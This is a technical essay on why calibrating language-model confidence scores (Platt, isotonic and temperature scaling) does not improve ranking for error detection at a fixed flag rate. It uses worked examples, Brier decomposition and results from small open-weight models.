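# Why calibrated confidence scores miss language-model errors, and how to test error detection at a fixed flag rate

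## Confidence, calibration and flagging: the terms and the methods

A language model is a program that generates text, and some of its answers are wrong. Suppose a reviewer has time to check only one answer in ten. The usual method is to check the tenth with the lowest confidence scores. A confidence score is a number meant to express how likely an answer is to be correct.

This works only if wrong answers tend to get the lowest scores. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) gives the example of a model that named Geoffrey Hinton, with 93% confidence, as the winner of the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, which Michio Sugeno won. A common remedy for such overconfidence is recalibration, which uses graded answers to adjust a model's scores after training so that they match observed accuracy. Better calibration often doesn't help the reviewer, because many recalibration methods change the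 values of the scores but not their order.

### Where confidence scores come from

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. On a multiple-choice question one can read off the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ of the $K$ answer letters and use the largest of the resulting probabilities as the confidence score:

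$$\hat p=\max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Scoring a free-text answer requires a rule for combining its token probabilities, such as multiplying them. The score then depends on the answer's length and wording as well as its content.

Another method is to ask the model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, then divide that number by 100 to get the score. This needs no access to the logits, but the numbers tend to cluster near the top of the scale. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, put factual and mathematical questions to five small open-weight models of the Qwen2.5 family. The models gave a confidence of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 responses on the 0–100 scale. The ranking of answers by confidence also depended heavily on the form of the request. The 0–100 scale and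 a scale of five verbal labels put the answers in nearly unrelated orders (a rank correlation of 0.13, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and count. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, draw $K$ samples, take the most common answer $\hat a$, and score it by its share of the samples:

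$$SC=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat a]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the bracketed condition holds and 0 otherwise, so six matching answers out of eight give 0.75. This score requires $K$ full runs of the model and can take only a few distinct values when $K$ is small. Any error that the model repeats every time also gets the maximum score.

Finally, people with access to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) can train a probe, a small classifier that uses those activations to predict whether the answer is correct.

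### Calibration and its usual measure

Calibration is agreement between scores and outcomes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8: if the scores are calibrated, about 80 of the predictions should be correct. Formally,

$$P(\text{correct}\mid \hat p=p)=p\quad\text{for every } p\in[0,1].$$

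No finite test contains enough answers at every exact value of $p$. In practice one groups answers with similar scores and compares each group's mean confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size:

$$ECE=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in group $m$, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and mean confidence.

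Take 1,000 answers in two groups. The model gives 600 of them a score of 0.9, and 480 of those (80%) are correct. It gives the other 400 a score of 0.6, and 260 of those (65%) are correct. Then

$$ECE=0.6\times|0.80-0.90|+0.4\times|0.65-0.60|=0.06+0.02=0.08.$$

The model is overconfident in the upper group and slightly underconfident in the lower one, and the absolute values stop the two gaps from cancelling.

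ECE depends somewhat on the choice of groups. Guo and colleagues use 15 of equal width, while Chhikara uses ten. When Ghosh and colleagues went from 15 groups to ten, the ECE of one score derived from internal activations fell from 0.050 to 0.034 on the same 842 questions. ECE values from papers with different groupings are therefore hard to compare.

### Ranking and flagging

The reviewer needs something that ECE does not measure. The ranking is the order of the answers from least to most confident, and its standard summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

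$$AUROC=P(s_{\text{correct}}>s_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12\,P(s_{\text{correct}}=s_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation of correct from wrong answers. In the example, 740 answers are correct and 260 are wrong. A random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one with probability $\frac{480}{740}\times\frac{140}{260}\approx0.35$, and the two tie with probability 0.49. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of about 0.59.

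Flagging an answer means sending it for review. If the reviewer can check 100 of the 1,000 answers, all 100 come from the 400 answers with a score of 0.6. Because those 400 are tied, the reviewer picks among them at random and finds 35 errors on average.

| Term | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | share of all answers sent for review | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| Error recall | share of all wrong answers that are among the flagged ones | 35 / 260 ≈ 13% |
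| Precision | share of flagged answers that are wrong | 35 / 100 = 35% |
| Coverage | share of answers not flagged (one minus the flag rate) | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| Selective risk | error rate among the answers not flagged | 225 / 900 = 25% |

A random choice of 100 answers would catch 26 errors on average, nine fewer than the score catches. A perfect ranking would fill all 100 places with wrong answers, for an error recall of 38%, the highest possible with 260 errors and 100 checks. For a given set of answers and a given flag rate, the number of errors among the flagged answers determines error recall, precision and selective risk. AUROC is a less precise guide to the reviewer's result because it averages over all pairs of correct and wrong answers, while the reviewer's result depends on which answers score in the lowest tenth.

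A confident-wrong answer is a wrong answer that counts as confident under a rule the tester must set before the test. If the rule is a score of 0.9 or more, all 120 wrong answers in the upper group are confident-wrong, and the reviewer reaches none of them until the flag rate passes 40%.

Recalibrating the example changes the 0.9 scores to 0.80 and the 0.6 scores to 0.65, which lowers the ECE from 0.08 to zero. The reviewer still starts with the same 400 answers and finds 35 errors.

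Two scores can also rank differently on calibration and on resolution, which measures how widely accuracy varies between groups with different scores. On the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every signal, stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement among ten samples (an ECE of 0.037 against 0.070), but agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the models' overall accuracy of 28%. Even after calibration, it never rose above 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and task. A score that varies so little gives a reviewer little help in choosing which answers to check, even if it closely matches average accuracy.

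The best source of confidence for ranking answers seems to depend on the model and the task. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that token probability and a measure based on the meaning of the answers both separated right from wrong better than confidence expressed in words, on every dataset it used. Del and colleagues tested three mid-sized reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, and found that stated confidence ranked answers better than agreement in most tests. With two samples per question in science and engineering subjects, the AUROC was 0.76 for stated confidence (averaged over the samples that gave the majority answer), 0.67 for agreement, and 0.80 for a plain average of the two. These models and the Qwen2.5 family are far smaller than the largest systems now in use, so the order of the methods may not carry over to those.

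### Three standard recalibration methods

Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling adjust a language model's confidence scores without changing the model. Each fits a curve on a calibration set, a batch of graded answers held out from training, and applies the curve to the scores of new answers. Guo and colleagues assume that the calibration set and the new answers come from the same distribution, so a curve fitted on school science questions may fail on legal ones.

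Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, wanted probabilities from support vector machines, a type of classifier whose raw output is not a probability. His solution was to train the classifier first and then fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve to its outputs. With raw score $z$, slope $a$ and intercept $b$, the recalibrated score is

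$$\hat q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}.$$

We choose the $a$ and $b$ that make the graded outcomes most likely. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, give Platt's original form as $1/(1+e^{Az+B})$. Its signs are reversed, so a negative $A$ corresponds to a positive slope $a$ here. Platt also moved the targets away from 0 and 1 to limit overfitting. His rule sets the target for a correct answer at $(N_++1)/(N_++2)$, where $N_+$ is the number of correct answers, so with eight correct answers the target is 0.9 instead of 1.

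Isotonic regression, which Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan brought to the calibration of classifiers in 2002, assumes no particular shape. Among all functions $f$ that never decrease, it picks the one closest to the outcomes in the calibration set,

$$\min_f\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(\hat p_i)-y_i\bigr)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The solution is a step function. Suppose four groups of equal size, in rising order of score, have accuracies of 50%, 70%, 60% and 90%. The dip from 70% to 60% violates the constraint, so the method merges the two middle groups and gives both a score of 0.65. Answers that used to have different scores now tie.

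Temperature scaling has a single parameter. Guo and colleagues divide all the logits by a number $T>0$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$\hat q=\max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the top option has a probability of 0.87 at $T=1$ and 0.67 at $T=2$. As $T$ grows, the confidence falls towards $1/K$, and as $T$ approaches zero, it rises towards 1. Temperature scaling uses the $T$ that makes the correct options in the calibration set most likely. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point out that if the model gets every question in a small calibration set right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, and the recalibrated model then gives its top option a probability of 1 on every question. They also trace the method back to a test of calibration that the statistician David Cox published in 1958.

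Temperature scaling is simple and works well. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. Most of their tests were on images, and none involved a modern language model.

Users of language models know temperature mainly as a setting that controls how random the generated text is. Recalibration uses the same formula, but Mattei and Loureiro note that people usually adjust the randomness setting by hand, without graded data. From here on, "temperature scaling" means the recalibration method.

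### What temperature scaling leaves unchanged

Temperature scaling divides a question's logits by a positive number, which keeps them in the same order. The most probable option therefore stays the same, and so does accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among methods that apply a linear transformation to the logits, only temperature scaling guarantees this.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as preserving the "ranking" of predictions, because the top option does not change. This is the ranking of options within one question, whereas the reviewer's queue ranks answers across questions. Keeping the same top option on every question does not guarantee that question 12 still comes before question 47 in the queue.

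With two options, the change leaves the order of the queue the same. The new confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits and always rises with it, so the new score is a strictly increasing function of the old one. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) uses this fact to argue that an AUROC gap between two of its classifiers reflects a real difference in ranking. With three or more options, the new confidence also depends on how the losing options share the remaining probability, so two questions can swap places in the queue.

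*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) measures the effect of temperature scaling on confidence scores for 554 placements by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in a collaborative task, 258 of them wrong. The best temperature was 16.5, an extreme correction. It cut the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157, while the AUROC went from 0.644 to 0.623, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

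## A worked example: two perfectly calibrated scores that catch different numbers of errors

Even if temperature scaling had removed all of the calibration error from GPT-4.1's scores, they might still have been useless for finding wrong answers, because two sets of scores can rank answers very differently and both have an ECE of zero. An invented example shows how much the rankings can differ.

A model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 of them wrong. Score A takes three values:

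| Score A | Answers | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 30 | 95% |
| 0.70 | 300 | 90 | 70% |
| 0.20 | 100 | 80 | 20% |

Score B is 0.80 for every answer. Both scores have an ECE of zero because accuracy equals the score in each of A's groups, and 80% of the 1,000 answers in B's single group are correct.

Suppose a reviewer can check 100 answers. With score A, the reviewer checks the 100 answers scored 0.20 and finds 80 errors. Score B is the same for every answer, so the reviewer picks 100 at random and finds 20 errors on average. With a perfect ranking, the reviewer would find 100 errors. The table shows the number of errors found and the error recall as the reviewer checks more answers.

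| Flag rate | Score A | Score B (average) | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 (40%) | 20 (10%) | 100 (50%) |
| 20% | 110 (55%) | 40 (20%) | 200 (100%) |
| 40% | 170 (85%) | 80 (40%) | 200 (100%) |

At a flag rate of 20%, the reviewer using score A checks every answer scored 0.20, then picks another 100 at random from the 300 scored 0.70, which finds 30 more errors on average. At 40%, the reviewer has checked every answer scored below 0.95. The remaining 30 errors are among the 600 answers tied at 0.95, so checking another 100 finds only five of them on average.

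These 30 errors are all confident-wrong under the rule used earlier, a score of 0.9 or more. Score B has no confident-wrong answers, but only because it never goes above 0.80. Counting confident-wrong answers separately for each score would therefore make B look better than A.

### Working out error recall from the scores

If a score is calibrated, one can work out how many errors a reviewer should expect to find without knowing which answers are wrong. Among answers with score $s$, a share $1-s$ is wrong, so each flagged answer adds $1-s$ to the expected number of errors. Writing $F$ for the set of flagged answers,

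$$\text{expected error recall}=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}(1-s_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-s_i)}.$$

For score A at a flag rate of 10%, this gives

$$\frac{100\times0.80}{600\times0.05+300\times0.30+100\times0.80}=\frac{80}{200}=40\%.$$

For score B, the formula gives $20/200$, or 10%. The actual number of errors in a new batch will vary around the expected number, so the formula is an approximation that improves as the batch grows. It also assumes that the reviewer chooses by score alone and breaks ties at random. Calibration determines only the average accuracy at each score, so a reviewer who also considered the question's topic might do better or worse.

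The same reasoning applies to high scores. If 600 answers have a calibrated score of 0.95, about 30 of them should be wrong. If none were wrong, the score would be underconfident. So confident wrong answers are not in themselves a sign of bad calibration. A calibrated score that is high but below 1 comes with some of them, and better calibration can't remove them.

Two more results hold for any score, calibrated or not. Let $f$ be the flag rate and $e$ the model's error rate. The reviewer checks $fn$ answers, and there are $en$ errors to find, so the number found can't exceed either. Dividing by $en$ gives a ceiling:

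$$\text{error recall}\le\min\left(1,\frac{f}{e}\right).$$

In the example, the highest possible error recall at a 10% flag rate is $0.10/0.20=50\%$, so score A's 40% is four fifths of the maximum. At the same flag rate, the maximum is 25% for a model that gets 40% of its answers wrong and 100% for one that gets 5% wrong. An error recall of 25% could therefore be the best possible result on a hard set of questions but a poor result on an easy one.

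The number of errors found also equals precision times the number of checks. Dividing that by $en$ gives

$$\text{error recall}=\text{precision}\times\frac{f}{e}.$$

At a 10% flag rate, score A has a precision of 80%, so its error recall is $0.80\times0.10/0.20=40\%$. If the reviewer picks answers at random, precision equals the error rate on average and error recall equals the flag rate, so the flag rate is the natural baseline. Higher precision guarantees higher recall only when $f/e$, the ratio of flag rate to error rate, stays the same, and it may differ between models. At the same 10% flag rate, a precision of 40% on a model with a 5% error rate gives a recall of 80%, twice score A's recall despite the lower precision.

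### Splitting the Brier score

ECE can't separate score A from score B, but the Brier score can. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$BS=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. Score A has a Brier score of 0.1075 and score B has one of 0.16.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts. Take groups of answers that share a score $s_k$, with size $n_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and let $\bar a$ be the overall accuracy. Then

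$$BS=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(s_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Calibration error is like ECE but squares the gaps, and resolution measures how much accuracy varies between groups. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, so changing the confidence scores doesn't affect it.

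| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0 | 0.0525 | 0.16 | 0.1075 |
| Score B | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The scores differ only in resolution, and about two thirds of A's resolution comes from the 100 answers at 0.20. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that the uncertainty term is the Brier score of a forecast that always states the average, as score B does. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) notes that a constant match forecast can be perfectly calibrated and have no resolution.

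The Brier score is still a poor guide for a reviewer because it mixes calibration with resolution. For this reason, Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, treat a score's probabilistic quality and its ranking separately. If a strictly increasing map lowers the Brier score, the whole improvement is in calibration error. The reviewer checks the same answers as before because the map preserves their ranking.

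Resolution alone isn't enough either, because it doesn't measure whether higher scores go with higher accuracy. Suppose we swap two of A's values, so that the 600 most accurate answers get 0.20 and the 100 least accurate get 0.95. The groups and their accuracies are the same, so resolution stays at 0.0525. But a reviewer who starts from the lowest scores now finds five errors in 100 checks instead of 80. The swap also raises the calibration error from zero to 0.39. A calibrated score can't be reversed like this, because a group with a higher score always has a higher accuracy.

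*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) derives the same kind of split for every strictly proper scoring rule, so none of this depends on squaring the differences. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result only by stating the true probability.

### Refinement

Statisticians have a stricter way to compare two calibrated scores, called refinement. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, consider two people who forecast rain every day. They call a forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of rain "well-calibrated but clearly useless", and they use refinement to rank the calibrated forecasters between this one and a perfect one.

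In *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, DeGroot (1987) defines one forecaster as at least as refined as another if adding randomness to the first one's forecasts can produce forecasts that behave statistically like the second one's. Score A is more refined than score B because replacing every value of A with 0.80 produces B, but adding randomness to B's identical values cannot recover A's three groups. DeGroot adds that anyone choosing between two calibrated forecasters will prefer the more refined one, whatever decision they face.

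For a reviewer this means at least as many errors found, on average, at every flag rate. The link is the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show what share of total income the poorest part of a population receives. Here $L(f)$ is the share of the sum of all scores that belongs to the lowest-scoring fraction $f$ of answers. DeGroot states that one calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another exactly when its Lorenz curve is nowhere higher. Putting $L(f)$ into the recall formula gives

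$$\text{expected error recall}=\frac{f-(1-e)\,L(f)}{e},$$

so a lower curve means a higher recall. For score A the scores add up to 800, and the lowest 100 answers account for 20 of that, so $L(0.10)=0.025$ and the recall is $(0.10-0.80\times0.025)/0.20=40\%$ again.

Many pairs of scores can't be compared in this way. Suppose score C gives 0.60 to 500 answers, including all 200 wrong ones, and 1.00 to the other 500. It is also perfectly calibrated. At a flag rate of 10%, it catches 40 errors on average, half as many as score A. At 50%, it catches all 200, while A catches 175. The two recall curves cross at a flag rate of about 43%, so the better score depends on how many answers the reviewer can check. AUROC barely reflects these differences, at 0.83 for A and 0.81 for C.

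DeGroot and Fienberg also prove that the overall result under any proper scoring rule splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. For the Brier score, the refinement part is uncertainty minus resolution. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) gives it as the average variance of the outcome among cases with the same forecast. Score A's refinement part is 0.1075, which comes from the mix of right and wrong answers within each of its three groups.

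### What recalibration can't repair

The 30 errors at 0.95 might be random slips that nobody could have predicted, or they might have something in common that the score doesn't reflect. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) separates these two possibilities.

In their example, a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. 80% of the answers are correct, and the other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. The ECE is zero, yet anyone who knew about the confusion could pick out every error. If the score had originally been 0.9, recalibrating it to 0.8 would reduce the mean squared error from 0.17 to 0.16, but all the answers would still have the same score.

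To put this in general terms, let $P$ be the score and $Y$ the outcome, and let $Z$ stand for all the information available about an answer, such as its text, length and topic. Write $m(Z)$ for the probability that the answer is correct given that information and $q(P)$ for the average accuracy at score $P$. If a function $\tau$ recalibrates the score, then

$$E\big[(Y-\tau(P))^2\big]=\underbrace{E[\text{Var}(Y\mid Z)]}_{\text{outcome noise}}+\underbrace{E[\text{Var}(m(Z)\mid P)]}_{\text{score insufficiency}}+\underbrace{E\big[(\tau(P)-q(P))^2\big]}_{\text{mapping error}}.$$

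Outcome noise is the error that would remain even with perfect use of everything in $Z$. Score insufficiency measures how much the chance of being correct varies among answers with the same score. Mapping error is the gap between the recalibrated score and the actual accuracy. Only mapping error contains $\tau$, so recalibration can't reduce the other two. If $Z$ shows which answers confuse minutes with hours, the original 0.17 consists of no outcome noise, 0.16 of score insufficiency and 0.01 of mapping error, which recalibration removes.

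Mapping error corresponds to Murphy's calibration error. The refinement part is the sum of outcome noise and score insufficiency, and the split between them depends on what $Z$ contains. The 600 answers at 0.95 contribute $0.6\times0.95\times0.05=0.0285$ to score A's Brier score. If the 30 errors in that group were exactly its time-conversion answers, all of the 0.0285 would be score insufficiency, and a reviewer who searched by topic could find these errors, which come last in score A's review order. If the errors were unpredictable slips, the 0.0285 would be noise, and searching by topic would not help find them. Score A would have the same values, ECE and Brier score in both cases.

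Merging groups in isotonic regression can add a further loss, which Dey and colleagues call the pooling gap. Their example has three equally common scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, with true accuracies of 0%, 100% and 50%. Isotonic regression merges the upper two groups and gives both a score of 0.75. The merged score is calibrated, but its squared error is 1/24 (about 0.04) higher than that of an unrestricted map, which could score each group at its own accuracy.

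How much information a real confidence score leaves out depends on what else is available. In one test, Dey and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B's answers to 598 mathematics problems and had the same model score each answer as true or false without seeing the correct solution. They calibrated these verdicts on 500 graded answers to easier problems, and used the verdicts on a separate set of problems to recalibrate the original confidence score.

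| Score on the 598 test problems | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.213 |
| Original confidence, recalibrated with the verdicts | 0.197 |
| Calibrated verdicts used directly | 0.155 |

The recalibrated score kept only about 27% of the improvement from using the verdicts directly. The second pass took 0.04 seconds per answer, compared with 11.2 seconds to generate the answer and its original confidence, although the timing covers only 16 answers. Probes might also provide such information.

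A gap like this suggests score insufficiency but doesn't strictly prove it. Dey and colleagues note that if every answer had a distinct score, the score would in principle identify the answer, and the insufficiency term would be zero. Some very irregular function of the score could then match the better predictor, though nobody could realistically learn it from a limited number of graded answers.

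### Auditing the errors that remain

Dey and colleagues also propose an audit for finding patterns of error such as confusing minutes with hours. It uses residuals, which are the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong) minus the score. When every score is 0.8, a correct answer has a residual of 0.2 and a wrong one has a residual of −0.8. In the minutes-and-hours example, the residuals average zero over all the answers but −0.8 over the answers containing that mistake.

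The tester first decides which features of an answer count and how to measure the similarity $k$ between two answers. With one answer for each of $J$ prompts, the audit calculates

$$\frac{1}{J(J-1)}\sum_{j\neq l} r_j\,r_l\,k(z_j,z_l),$$

where $r_j$ is the residual of answer $j$ and $z_j$ its features. Two similar answers that are both wrong contribute a positive product. If residuals have nothing to do with the features, positive and negative products tend to cancel. To judge whether the total is larger than chance would produce, the audit multiplies each prompt's contribution, after subtracting the average, by a random number, recalculates the total many times, and compares the real total with the results. When there are several answers per prompt, the audit leaves out pairs from the same prompt. Such answers often share a mistake, which could look like a wider pattern when there is none.

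The paper's simulations used a calibrated score and two hidden groups of equal size. Accuracy was five percentage points above the score in one group and five points below it in the other. Given the features that identify the groups, the audit detected the difference in 13% of runs with 100 prompts, 44% with 500 and 98% with 2,000. A test that used only the score gave a positive result in about 5% of runs at every sample size, which was the chosen false-alarm rate. When the gap was ten points each way, the audit detected it in 36% of runs with 100 prompts and 97% with 500. An audit of 100 answers can therefore easily miss a difference that matters.

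The authors used a related method on real model answers. They used a decision tree to group one batch of answers by their features, then tested on a second batch whether the score was systematically wrong in any group. If it was, they shifted that group's scores and checked on a third batch whether the shift helped. In 300 runs on scores based on token likelihood, they made seven such corrections. All seven lowered the squared error on the third batch, by between 0.025 and 0.059, although none passed their most conservative statistical test. In 1,440 runs on a different score, which they had trained on graded answers and already recalibrated, they found nothing to correct. Those runs had only 75 to 100 audit prompts each, so they are weak evidence that the score had no systematic errors.

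All seven groups depended on the length of the answer. One of them, from a small Qwen model, contained 510 test answers with a mean confidence of 0.916, but only 1.2% were correct. All 20 of the long answers examined had hit the limit of 1,024 tokens and stopped before giving a final answer. A likelihood-based score probably misses the truncation because the tokens in half a calculation can be as predictable as those in a finished one.

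A reviewer who checked the answers in order of confidence, lowest first, would reach most of these very late. But once the cause was known, a simple rule that selects answers of exactly 1,024 tokens could replace the learned group. In the final test of 1,435 prompts with eight answers each, this rule selected 498 answers, of which 494 were wrong, giving a precision of 99% at a flag rate of about 4%. Applying the rule requires no confidence scores or graded answers.

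## Eleven small models that state their confidence: calibration repaired, error detection unchanged

Score B in the invented example was perfectly calibrated but useless to a reviewer, because it gave every answer the same confidence. Real models can come close to this. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, answered only 33.7% of a set of school science questions correctly, but its median stated confidence was at least 0.80. Platt scaling cut its ECE from 0.497 to 0.022 but left its AUROC at 0.522.

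### The models and the questions

The eleven models are five from the Qwen2.5 family, three from Llama and three from Gemma 3. Each answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. The prompt asked for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. Fitting the recalibration used 200 questions from each set, which left 1,271 ARC questions and 617 TruthfulQA questions for the test. Including the questions used for recalibration, the models made 25,168 predictions.

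In the TruthfulQA data, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so always choosing the first letter would have scored 100%. A model that tended to pick the first option would have looked knowledgeable, and the record of which answers were wrong would have been useless for testing its confidence. Shen shuffled the options before running any model, which reduced the score for always choosing the first letter to 24.8%.

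Other question sets have the same problem. *GPQA Diamond*, a set of difficult science questions, also stores the correct answer first, and *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) kept that order when showing the questions to people. Participants chose the first option 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on sets with shuffled options.

Ten of the eleven models gave a usable confidence for at least 99% of their answers. Llama3.2-1B did so for only 71.6%, and in practice Shen would send the rest straight to a person.

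### Why Platt scaling leaves the flagged answers the same

Shen uses the logit of the stated confidence $c$ as the raw score in Platt's curve:

$$g(c)=\sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(c)+b\bigr),\qquad \text{logit}(c)=\ln\frac{c}{1-c},\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A stated confidence of 0 or 1 has an infinite logit, so one must first move it slightly inside the range. If the slope $a$ is positive, $g$ is strictly increasing.

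Now let $g$ be any strictly increasing map, and suppose the reviewer flags every answer that scores below some cutoff.

1. Take a cutoff $t$ on the original scores. Since $g$ is strictly increasing, $s_i<t$ exactly when $g(s_i)<g(t)$. The cutoff $g(t)$ on the new scores therefore flags the same answers.
2. Take a cutoff $u$ on the new scores. If it flags everything, a high enough cutoff on the original scores does too. Otherwise, let $t$ be the lowest original score among the unflagged answers. Every answer below $t$ is flagged, by the choice of $t$. Every answer at or above $t$ has a new score of at least $g(t)\ge u$, so it is unflagged. The cutoff $t$ on the original scores therefore flags the same answers as $u$.
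3. The original and new scores thus allow exactly the same flagged sets. Error recall, precision, coverage and selective risk depend only on which answers are in the flagged set and which answers are wrong, so none of them changes. Neither does the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage for every cutoff.
4. AUROC compares the scores of correct and wrong answers in pairs. The map preserves every inequality and every tie, so each pair counts as before.

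*proxymate* (2026) gives the same argument for AUROC and concludes that a score with a poor ranking needs replacing, since recalibration can't fix it.

One of Shen's cases shows the first two steps. Qwen2.5-14B gave a wrong answer to a legal question about domestic violence with a stated confidence of 0.90. Platt scaling lowered this to 0.696, just under the cutoff of 0.702, so the answer went to a person. A cutoff on the original scores would also have caught the error if it were set at the stated confidence, slightly above 0.90, that Platt scaling maps to 0.702.

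A negative slope would reverse the order. The reviewer would start with the answers the model was most confident about, and the AUROC would become one minus its old value. This happens if higher stated confidence goes with lower accuracy in the calibration set. A slope of zero would make all answers tie.

All 22 slopes in the study (eleven models on two tasks) were positive, perhaps partly by luck. In five of the 22 model-task pairs, the AUROC on the test questions was below 0.5, meaning wrong answers tended to score slightly higher than correct ones. With rankings this weak, a different set of 200 calibration questions might have produced a negative slope.

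### How well stated confidence ranked the answers

The table gives six of the 22 model-task pairs. The AUROC applies to both the stated confidence and its Platt-scaled version.

| Model and task | Accuracy | ECE as stated | ECE after Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, ARC | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.022 | 0.522 |
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Llama3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.067 | 0.519 |
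| Gemma3-12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Gemma3-12B, TruthfulQA | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.085 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

Platt scaling lowered the ECE in 21 of the 22 pairs. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, which also had the best AUROC in the study.

For a perfectly calibrated score, the AUROC determines how far apart the scores are. Take two answers with calibrated scores $s>s'$. The chance that only the first is correct is $s(1-s')$, the chance that only the second is correct is $s'(1-s)$, and the difference between these is $s-s'$. Averaging over all pairs gives

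$$\text{mean of }|s-s'|=2\,\bar a(1-\bar a)\,(2\,AUROC-1),$$

where $\bar a$ is the overall accuracy. With an accuracy of 0.337 and an AUROC of 0.522, the result is 0.02. So if Platt scaling had calibrated Qwen2.5-0.5B perfectly on ARC, two random answers would differ by only two percentage points on average. Its low ECE comes from giving nearly every answer about the same score, as score B does.

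High accuracy doesn't guarantee a useful ranking either. Gemma3-12B got about 137 of the 1,271 ARC questions wrong. A reviewer who checked 127 answers at random would find about 14 of these errors. With an AUROC of 0.509, checking the 127 least confident answers would probably do little better.

The larger models were better calibrated before any correction because they were more accurate, not because they expressed more doubt. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 in every pair, so higher accuracy narrowed the gap between accuracy and confidence.

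*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a similar pattern in seven models tested on 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95 or higher, and AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. Cacioli argues that recalibration can't recover distinctions the model never expressed. The models did seem to have some relevant information, since questions more of them got wrong tended to receive lower average confidence.

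Llama 3.1 8B had the highest of those AUROCs, 0.683, but reached only 0.538 and 0.519 in Shen's tests. Those tests used different questions and prompts, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but the same model's stated confidence can evidently be more useful in one setting than in another.

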